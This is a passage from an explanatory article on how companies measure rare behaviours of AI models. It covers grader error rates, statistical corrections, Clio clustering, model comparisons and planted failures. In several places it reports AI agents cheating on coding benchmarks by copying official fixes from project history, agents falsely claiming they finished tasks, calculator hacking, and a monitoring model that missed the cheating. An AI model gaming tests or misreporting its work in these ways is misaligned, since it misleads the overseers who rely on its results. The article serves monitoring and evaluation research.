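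The evidence for the assumption is thin. It comes only from calculator hacking, and Williams and colleagues call it limited because that behaviour was relatively common. At the rate it later reached in GPT-5.4's traffic, calculator hacking would occur about 250 times in a sample of 700,000. A better test would hide 10 examples of an invented misbehaviour in the sample and see whether the search found them. The search of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new type of misbehaviour, which is good evidence that there was no common new type that the search can detect, but much weaker evidence that nothing new occurred at a rate of around 0.003%.

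### One try per question

Many tests ask a model each question once. Suppose one model always fails the same 2% of questions, while another has a 2% chance of failing any question each time it is asked. Both score about 98% on such a test. If a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first model still scores 98%, while the second scores about 92%.

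*Humanity's First Exam* separates these cases by asking every question six times. Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance of four correct answers in a row as the share of all possible sets of four answers, chosen from the six, that are entirely correct. A question scores 1 if all six answers were right, one-third if five were, one-fifteenth if four were, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the scores of four closely related questions estimates the chance that all 16 answers, four to each question, are correct.

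The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and 94% to 98% when they had to answer the same question correctly four times. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%. Some of that drop is inevitable because one mistake fails the whole group of questions, so the 86% average doesn't mean that these models get 14% of answers wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all tries, it would have scored about 70% on the 16-answer test. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

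The strict score can also fall sharply when the single-try score falls only slightly. When GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort was set to low instead of very high, its single-try score fell by 3 points, to 94.9%, but its strict score fell by 18 points, to 74.3%. A company deciding whether to reduce the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, might accept a 3-point drop but be alarmed by an 18-point one.

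More reasoning helped much less with images, and misread images caused about 73% of the wrong answers. It is unknown whether people would be more consistent, because human raters tried only one question from each group, once each. They got 90.8% right, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

Repeated sampling also matters for safety testing. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a test with 90 prompts and 9,000 responses per model, and warns that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the number of failures they would produce at scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that sampling repeatedly produced a harmful response to significantly more requests than sampling once.

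Even six correct answers out of six don't rule out frequent failure on a question. A model that fails it 39% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering correctly all six times, because (1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 correct answers in a row to that question.

Repeating prompts is also an inefficient way to estimate an average rate. In an example of Miller's where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while asking twice as many questions cuts it by half. A team that wants to know how common a fault is should therefore test new prompts rather than repeat old ones. Repeats are worthwhile when failure on a particular prompt, such as a message from someone considering suicide, would be serious.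 Even then, some methods can estimate very small failure rates from far fewer samples.

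## How can an imperfect automated grader measure a rare behaviour?

The sample sizes in the last section assumed that someone reads every response and labels it correctly. Few companies can pay enough people to do that. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, had the same difficulty with posts that break its rules. Human reviewers took days or weeks to label a sample, so the company could only produce monthly or quarterly estimates of how often users saw such posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest gave the labelling to a language model. The company now gets an estimate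 every day, and each label costs about 95% less.

Researchers often call such a grader an "LLM judge". Engineers write a prompt that defines the behaviour, then add the response to be graded and sometimes the rest of the conversation. The grader returns a label and usually a short reason. At Pinterest, the policy prompt is about 3,000 tokens long and the reason is at most 100. Before relying on a grader, a company compares the grader's labels with experts' labels for the same items.

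That comparison gives the grader's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged). Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either, because if 1 conversation in 10,000 shows a behaviour, a grader that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns similarly about judges that accept nearly every answer.

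### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 100 in every million conversations show a behaviour, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flagged conversations are true cases, a precision of 8%. A team that reported the flagged rate as the prevalence would give a figure eleven times the true one.

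The same grader would do well with a common behaviour, reaching 90% precision at a prevalence of 1%. Its precision would fall to 47% at 1 in 1,000 and to less than 1% at 1 in 100,000. To reach 90% precision at 1 in 10,000, the grader would need a specificity of 99.999%. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

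Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that automated graders at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model re-examined the flags and did not confirm 94% of them. The team then rewrote many of the grading instructions so that only clear and serious failures counted, and changed the model behind some graders. They also ran most graders three to five times on each response and counted a failure only if every run agreed. On 2,482 artificial test cases, precision rose from 0.6% to 49%.

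Requiring agreement between runs also discards true cases. If each run independently catches 90% of them, all three runs will catch only 73%. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so requiring agreement probably discards fewer true cases than this, but also removes fewer false alarms. MagicSchool's new graders caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test, but the team had deliberately made those failures unmistakable. It had also tuned the graders on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure the improvement.

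### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A company that knows its grader's error rates can work back from the flagged rate to the true one. If *p* is the true prevalence, *f* the flagged rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

*f* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *p*).

The first term counts the true cases that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *f* = (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)*p* + (1 − *Sp*), so

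*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) is a short modern account of it. In the example, the formula subtracts the 1,000 expected false alarms from the 1,090 flags and divides the remaining 90 by 0.899, which gives about 100, the true number of cases.

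The difficulty is that 1,090 and 1,000 are nearly equal, so a tiny error in the specificity can change the answer completely. Here is what the same 1,090 flags per million would imply at other specificities:

| Actual specificity | True cases per million |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −11 (impossible) |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.95% | about 660 |
| 100% | about 1,210 |

Errors in sensitivity distort the estimate much less. If the grader caught 45% of true cases instead of 90%, the estimate would only double, to 200.

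In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if that person had tested negative, and below zero if one more of the 32 had tested positive.

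A 2020 survey of Covid-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same weakness. About 1.5% of participants tested positive, while the test's false-positive rate was about 0.5%, according to *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020). The team first estimated the false-positive rate from 371 samples known to be negative. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) shows that with so few samples, nearly every method of calculating an interval for prevalence gave a range that included zero. The team then collected 2,953 more results from known negatives. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites two reanalyses that still gave wide ranges, of 0% to 2.1% and 0.27% to 3.21%.

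### Error bars for a corrected rate

A corrected rate needs an error bar that includes the uncertainty about the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this approximate variance:

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *p*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Suppose the model grades *n* = 1,000,000 conversations, and people check its labels on *m*₀ = 10,000 harmless conversations and *m*₁ = 200 true cases. For an estimate of 100 cases per million, the standard error is about 350 per million. About 99% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, so grading more conversations would hardly reduce the error.

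If people labelled 10,000 random conversations without a grader, the standard error would be only 100 per million. A grader whose false alarms far outnumber the true cases can therefore make an estimate worse, even after a mathematically correct adjustment.

The correction works better when the behaviour is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new plausible values for the sensitivity and specificity, and took the middle 95% of the results. With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range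 is tolerable if many pairs are similar, but far too wide for measuring a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

A company may only want to know whether a behaviour's rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the rate of flags, and tests whether the grader's flag rate is below it. With the grader in the example, a limit of 100 true cases per million becomes a limit of 1,090 flags per million. The grader would still raise 1,000 flags per million if the behaviour never occurred, so a true rate at the limit is hard to distinguish from zero.

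### Choosing which conversations people read

A team makes better use of its reviewers' time if the grader helps decide which conversations they read. Suppose the team can label 10,000 conversations by hand. If it chose them all at random, it would expect to find one true case and would have a 37% chance of finding none. Instead, it can label all 1,090 conversations the grader flagged and a random 8,910 of the unflagged ones. This is a stratified sample, meaning the team divides the conversations into groups and samples each group separately.

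The reviewers find the 90 true cases among the flagged conversations, and each of these counts once. Each unflagged conversation they read represents about 112 unflagged conversations (998,910 ÷ 8,910), so a true case found there counts as 112. In general, each labelled conversation gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection. The weights correct the bias from reading so many flagged conversations. The standard error falls from 100 to about 33 per million. Random sampling would need nearly 90,000 labels to reach the same precision.

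The missed cases are still hard to estimate. Only 10 of the 998,910 unflagged conversations are true cases, so the reviewers will find none about 91% of the time, and the estimate will be 90. In most other samples they will find one, and the estimate will be 202. Even when they find none, the upper limit from the rule of three is more than 300 missed cases per million.

If a grader gives a score instead of a yes or no, the team can read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold. Pinterest does something similar when it selects posts for its grader to label. A post's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from a separate model. With the same number of labels, this raised the share of rule-breaking posts in the sample six to eleven times. Every post keeps some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for posts that are never picked.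 Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself did, because a few posts then had very large weights.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a simpler design, in which the team groups responses by score, samples each group in proportion to its size and averages the human labels. In the paper's main tests, using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced its mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. But the paper studied common outcomes, such as which of two responses people preferred. For the behaviour in the example, proportional sampling would assign only 11 of 10,000 labels to flagged conversations and barely improve the estimate.

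Unequal sampling is therefore necessary for rare behaviours, but Liu and colleagues found that it could increase the error when the grader was confident about responses on which human labels varied. When they used early labels to decide where to collect more, some of their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity altogether. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from older survey techniques, a model grades a large sample and people label a small random sample as well. The team then subtracts the grader's average error:

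estimate = grader's rate in the large sample − (grader's rate − human rate in the small sample).

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 100,000 responses for flattery. In another 1,000 responses, people find 100 cases of flattery, while the grader flags 125. It has caught 90 of the true cases, missed 10 and raised 35 false alarms. Its rate is 2.5 percentage points too high, so the estimate is 12% − 2.5% = 9.5%. The 95% margin of error is

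1.96 √(*σ*²(error)/*n* + *σ*²(grader)/*N*),

where *n* and *N* are the sizes of the small and large samples. *σ*²(error) is the variance of the difference between the grader's label and the human one, and *σ*²(grader) is the variance of the grader's own labels. Here the margin is 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 points from the 1,000 human labels alone. People would have had to label almost 2,000 responses to do as well without the grader.

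The gain from prediction-powered inference depends on how often the grader and the human labellers disagree. In the earlier example of a rare behaviour, they disagree on 1,010 conversations per million, although only 100 are true cases. Prediction-powered inference would have about ten times the variance of human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by multiplying the grader's contribution by a number chosen to suit the grader's quality. A value of 0 ignores the grader, and a value of 1 gives the original method. The best value in this example is about 0.08, which reduces the variance by only 7% compared with human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference with a simple random sample is therefore much better suited to widespread behaviours than to rare ones. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the method with stratified sampling,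 which gives narrower intervals when the grader is more accurate on some kinds of response than on others.

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the share of true cases differs between the labelled set and the traffic, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. This is an advantage for rare behaviours because the team has to look for true cases outside a random sample. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one. But cases taken from user reports or written by staff may be easier to recognise than typical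 ones, which would make the grader's sensitivity look too high.

Random human checks can keep an estimate valid even when the grader is bad. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested graders that were biased, that made the same mistakes, or that all failed on the same 8% of items. The confidence intervals remained valid in each case, because their validity comes from randomly choosing which items people check. They also remain valid if the team looks at the results repeatedly as labels come in.

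### A cheap screen before a strong grader

Running a strong model on every conversation is expensive, so companies often have a cheaper model discard the obviously irrelevant ones first, as Sharma and colleagues did in the Claude study.

Each stage misses some true cases. If the screen keeps 90% of true cases and the grader catches 90% of those, the company finds 81%. But the screen also greatly reduces false alarms. If it passes only 5% of harmless conversations and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the 1,000 false alarms in the example fall to 50, and precision rises to 62%. The improvement will be smaller if both models misjudge the same conversations.

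A team that checks only the conversations that reached the second stage will see the grader's 90% but miss any cases the screen discarded. People also need to check a random sample of the discarded conversations.

A small model can be a better screen than a large one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that claimed to have finished a task when they had not. When each method could flag 10% of the agents' runs, a small classifier based on word frequencies caught 72% of these false successes. The best LLM judge caught 13%, barely more than the 10% that random selection would catch. The classifier took about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with four seconds for the judge. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise the total above 72%, because it would check only the runs the classifier had flagged.

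### OpenAI's mental-health estimates

OpenAI faced these problems when it estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people.

The message rate of 0.01% is 1 in 10,000, the same prevalence as in the worked example. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and explained in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

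OpenAI did not publish a sensitivity, specificity or margin of error with these estimates, so outsiders can't correct them. If 0.01% is the share of messages that the grader flagged, the grader's false-alarm rate can't be above 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in the example. Half the flags could still be false, but if the grader also missed half of the true cases, the errors would cancel out and 0.01% would be correct.

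If the figures for users and messages came from the same grader, they offer a rough check on its false alarms. Users send about 26 messages a week each, so false alarms scattered at random would fall on many different users. If they made up more than about a quarter of the flagged messages, they would push the share of flagged users above 0.07%. But false alarms can also cluster. A novelist writing about a character with delusions might set off the grader many times in a week.

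OpenAI also had clinicians review more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses in serious mental-health situations and judge whether the responses were desirable. OpenAI reported that the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. This figure does not measure the accuracy of the prevalence estimates, because the clinicians were not judging whether users showed symptoms.

Their disagreement does show that the human labels every correction depends on can be hard to establish. Two reviewers who each made independent mistakes on 15% of cases would agree about 75% of the time. If one such reviewer checked the 1,090 flagged conversations in the example, they would confirm about 77 of the 90 true cases but also 150 of the 1,000 false alarms. They would therefore count about 227 true cases, more than double the real number. A majority vote of three such reviewers would reduce the wrongly confirmed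 cases to about 60, unless the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. Pinterest uses three-person votes to validate its grader.

### What a falling rate shows

In the same announcement, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 on October 3 had reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. For psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, it gave results from three kinds of measurement:

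| Measurement | Earlier model | Fall in undesirable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from production traffic | GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% |
| Automated tests | GPT-5 of August 15 | about 90% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o | 39% |

These results all point in the same direction but measure different things. The clinicians compared the update with a different model. In the automated tests, reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly. But OpenAI ran both models on the same new tests, so a change in definition can't explain the difference.

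Production traffic is harder to compare over time. Suppose a company finds 200 bad responses in 1,000 sensitive conversations, a rate of 20%. It then widens its definition of "sensitive" to include another 1,000 milder conversations, with 20 bad responses. The rate falls to 11%, although the model hasn't improved. OpenAI did not explain how it kept its production samples comparable, and it warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones.

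A change in the grader can affect the number of flags more than a change in the model's behaviour. In the example with 1,090 flags per million, halving the number of true cases would lower the flags by only 4%, to 1,045. Improving the specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% would lower them by 46%, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to the model behind one grader cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day, and the team had to confirm that the products hadn't become worse.

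Where privacy rules allow, companies can guard against this by keeping old conversations and regrading them with the new definition and grader. Pinterest periodically relabels past samples for this reason, and tries to keep its grader on a fixed model version.

A grader's error rates may depend on whose responses it reads, so using the same grader for both models doesn't always make the comparison fair. A new model might fail in a subtler way that the grader seldom notices, and the measured rate would fall even if the model failed just as often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in tests on biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on another's. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by that quantity, so it magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Applying one model's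 error rates to both produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. To verify a fall in the rate, people therefore need to label a sample of responses from each model.

### Problems that no single message contains

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) uses examples from an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand to show what a grader can miss when it reads one message at a time. In one test, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The cart contains milk, but a grader that reads only a polite confirmation would find nothing wrong with it.

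Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 of these test conversations, and the automated pass-or-fail check caught none of them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, however, the grading model wrote notes about 114 problems with the cart or the confirmation step. Its instructions had no category for such problems, and it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use the grader's scores anyway, and responded only to technical failures and a few fixed rules. This was one small company's system, but it shows that a low flagged rate can result from the categories that the grader has to use. The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct this afterwards, because with no flags and no false alarms its estimate is zero whatever sensitivity the team assumes.

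Giving the grader the whole conversation helps, but it costs more and can confuse the model. Rohlfs and colleagues show many of their graders only a single response for that reason. Combining flags on separate messages doesn't solve the problem either. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and a conversation counts as a case when any of its 20 messages is flagged, about 2% of harmless conversations will count as cases.

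Some risks extend beyond one conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes users who show subtle signs of harmful intent in one chat and then make a related request in another, where it looks harmless by itself. OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later chats. A grader would need similar information to count such cases, so the company would have to keep sensitive conversations and link those from the same person.

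## How can failures that nobody has named be found?

A grader looks for the behaviours that its instructions describe. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents fix known bugs in real software. Some agents copied the official fix from the project's version history. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick.

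To find a problem that nobody has described, a company can group similar conversations and look through the groups, have a model read a random sample for anything odd, or compare two versions of a model or two parts of its traffic. These methods produce leads, which a person then has to judge.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

Anthropic built Clio so that its staff could see how people use Claude without reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the original version, which worked as follows:

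1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user is asking for. Each question is called a facet. The instructions tell the model to leave out names and other private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It places that many centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle.
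4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A larger model names and describes each remaining cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest ones from outside.
6. A model removes clusters whose descriptions contain private information, and Clio arranges the rest in a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test its accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it put 84% under the right topic. Human reviewers found that 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations were accurate, and that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster.

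These results show that Clio sorts common topics well. They provide little evidence about rare topics, because each artificial topic had nearly 1,000 chats on average, or about faults in the model's responses. If Claude inserts a Thai greeting into a recipe, Clio will group the conversation with other recipes when the facet is what the user wanted. Finding the greeting requires a facet about the response, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the published accuracy figures don't cover facets of that kind.

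Clio has still found problems that nobody had specified. In one cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Tamkin and colleagues also looked for clusters in which the results from Anthropic's safety classifiers did not match a separate model's rating of how concerning the conversations were. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

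### Why small clusters disappear

*CLIOPATRA*, a 2026 paper on attacking Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a pattern would have to occur at least once in 5,000 to reach that size, even if k-means put every case together. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would produce two or three cases. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so these cases would probably join a larger one on a related subject, and its description wouldn't mention them. If they formed their own cluster, Clio would drop it for being too small.

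Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Turning off the minimums keeps small clusters visible, but it doesn't help with cases that k-means has already mixed into large ones.

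Privacy concerns raise the minimum sizes. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's. *Urania* (2025) describes a tool similar to Clio with a formal guarantee, differential privacy, under which adding or removing any one record barely changes the probability of any output. A tool with that guarantee can't reliably reveal a pattern that occurs only once. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applied such a tool to requests for Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

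Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, let three outside institutions use it for their own studies. Specialists at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify users from the resulting clusters, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will also hide more rare patterns.

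### Asking a model what went wrong

A model can also audit a random sample of responses with an open question, such as whether the assistant did anything it shouldn't have. An audit like this uncovered calculator hacking. In Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, an AI agent reads records of other agents' work and suggests ways in which they fail. The user can then turn a suggestion into detailed instructions for a grader that measures how common that failure is.

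The wording of the question strongly affects the results. Anthropic found that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it produces a criticism even when the assistant behaved well. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so a correct answer given without hedging may end up in a cluster named "overconfidence". In the outside studies, Anthropic withheld all the results for one facet because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading.

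Anthropic recommends giving the model a "nothing notable" option. It also warns against treating cluster sizes as measures of prevalence, because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Once researchers have used the clusters to choose categories, a grader with those fixed categories is better for measuring rates.

### Comparing versions and groups

An auditing model can mistake a fault for normal behaviour, as Claude did with the version history. Comparisons partly avoid this problem because they can reveal differences even when nothing seems wrong.

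Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. For each prompt, another model listed the differences between the two responses. The researchers clustered these differences, turned each cluster into a hypothesis such as "model A uses more tables", and checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. When they compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they found several undocumented changes. The share of responses with tables, for example, had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

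Hodoscope, built by Zhong and colleagues, compares groups of AI agents, or one agent on different tasks. A model summarises each action without project-specific details, and the tool places the summaries on a map where similar actions lie close together. It then highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. On Commit0, a programming test, the area highlighted for MiniMax-M2.5 contained searches of a project's history for the original code. Nobody had reported this loophole. After the organisers closed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

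The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching a confirmed case of cheating:

| Test | Hodoscope's order | Same method without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope's order saved a lot of reading in all three tests, but the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. In the other two, starting with the most common kinds of action within the group worked nearly as well.

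A fault that all the groups share won't stand out in a comparison. Most models describe time as a river, for example, so comparing two of them would probably not reveal the habit. A fault that occurs in only one agent's run may not form a visible cluster either. And many differences, like the extra tables, are not faults.

Once people have identified a new fault, they can describe it to a grader, but this can make the grader worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to their graders' instructions. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the share of cheating cases that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36% to 44%. For GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger grader, the share fell from 86% to 58%, possibly because the examples made it more likely to miss other kinds of cheating.

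### Thousands of comparisons

Automated comparisons can cover a great many features. *BehaviorBox* (2025), for instance, looks for differences between models at roughly the level of single words in context. Suppose a company compares 10,000 features of two model versions, and only 20 have really changed. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the company will get about 499 false leads and 16 real ones.

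Dividing the 5% among all 10,000 tests would remove nearly all the false leads. But with the same amount of data, each real change would have only about a 4% chance of being detected, so the company would expect to find fewer than one of the 20. It could instead retest the 515 leads on a second sample of the same size, which would leave about 25 false leads and 13 real ones. Kempf and colleagues used their 500 extra prompts for a similar purpose.

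Retesting removes leads that arose by chance, but it removes leads caused by differences in what users ask only if both versions get the same prompts.

### OpenAI's goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still too rare to cause much alarm.

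A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger rise in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI compared different parts of its traffic and traced two-thirds of the mentions to the rarely used "Nerdy" personality. That personality's instructions called for "playful use of language", which explained part of the pattern.

To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare responses the model had written during training that contained the creature words with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. If the words had made no difference to the reward, the figure should have been around 50%.

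The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins rose with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which some of the highly rewarded responses contained goblins, later training reused the model's own responses as examples, and the model became even more likely to mention goblins. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

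OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, published in The Decoder, quotes the instruction.

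Luck played a large part in the first discovery. The complaints that prompted the check were about tone, and "goblin" was on the list only because one researcher had happened to come across the word and mentioned it. Luck mattered less to the fix, because OpenAI didn't look for the cause until the habit had become hard to miss.

The company had enough data to detect the rise in "goblin". Suppose the word had appeared in 1 in 100,000 responses before the launch (the real rate is not public). Detecting a 175% rise would take about 1 million responses from each version, or about 4 million if the company tested 50,000 words at once and divided the 5% false-alarm rate among them. ChatGPT produces that many responses in a few minutes. But a new version probably changes the frequency of many words, so someone would still have had to pick "goblin" from a long list and decide that it mattered. Counting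 words also wouldn't reveal a fault like calculator hacking, which has no telltale word.

### Planting known failures

An audit that finds no problems is reassuring only if it would have found one had it existed. A team can test this by hiding known failures in the sample and counting how many the audit finds. Tamkin and colleagues tested the model that checks Clio's output for private information in this way. They added invented private details to 630 cluster descriptions and mixed these with 607 clean ones. The model classified 98% of the descriptions correctly.

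Suppose a team plants 50 cases of one fault in a sample and the audit finds 40. The audit's estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 67% to 89%. If the audit also finds 12 real cases of the same fault, the sample probably contains about 15. This assumes that the planted cases are as hard to find as the real ones, but invented cases are often more obvious. The number of planted cases also matters, because a clustering tool might easily find a fault with 100 cases but miss one with five.

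Kempf and colleagues tested their comparison methods on models that researchers had trained to have a particular fault. One model gave risky financial advice, and both methods detected it. Another had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and both methods missed this. The team then found that the model had never expressed this in its responses to their prompts, so reading those responses could not have revealed the fault. Few of the prompts had given the model any reason to express the assumption.

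A team can also test an audit on faults that already exist. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) first identifies groups of questions on which a model often fails, then tests whether automated methods can find those groups. But in both kinds of test, the researchers already know what the fault is, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the audit will detect a kind of fault nobody has imagined.

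### The Good–Turing estimate

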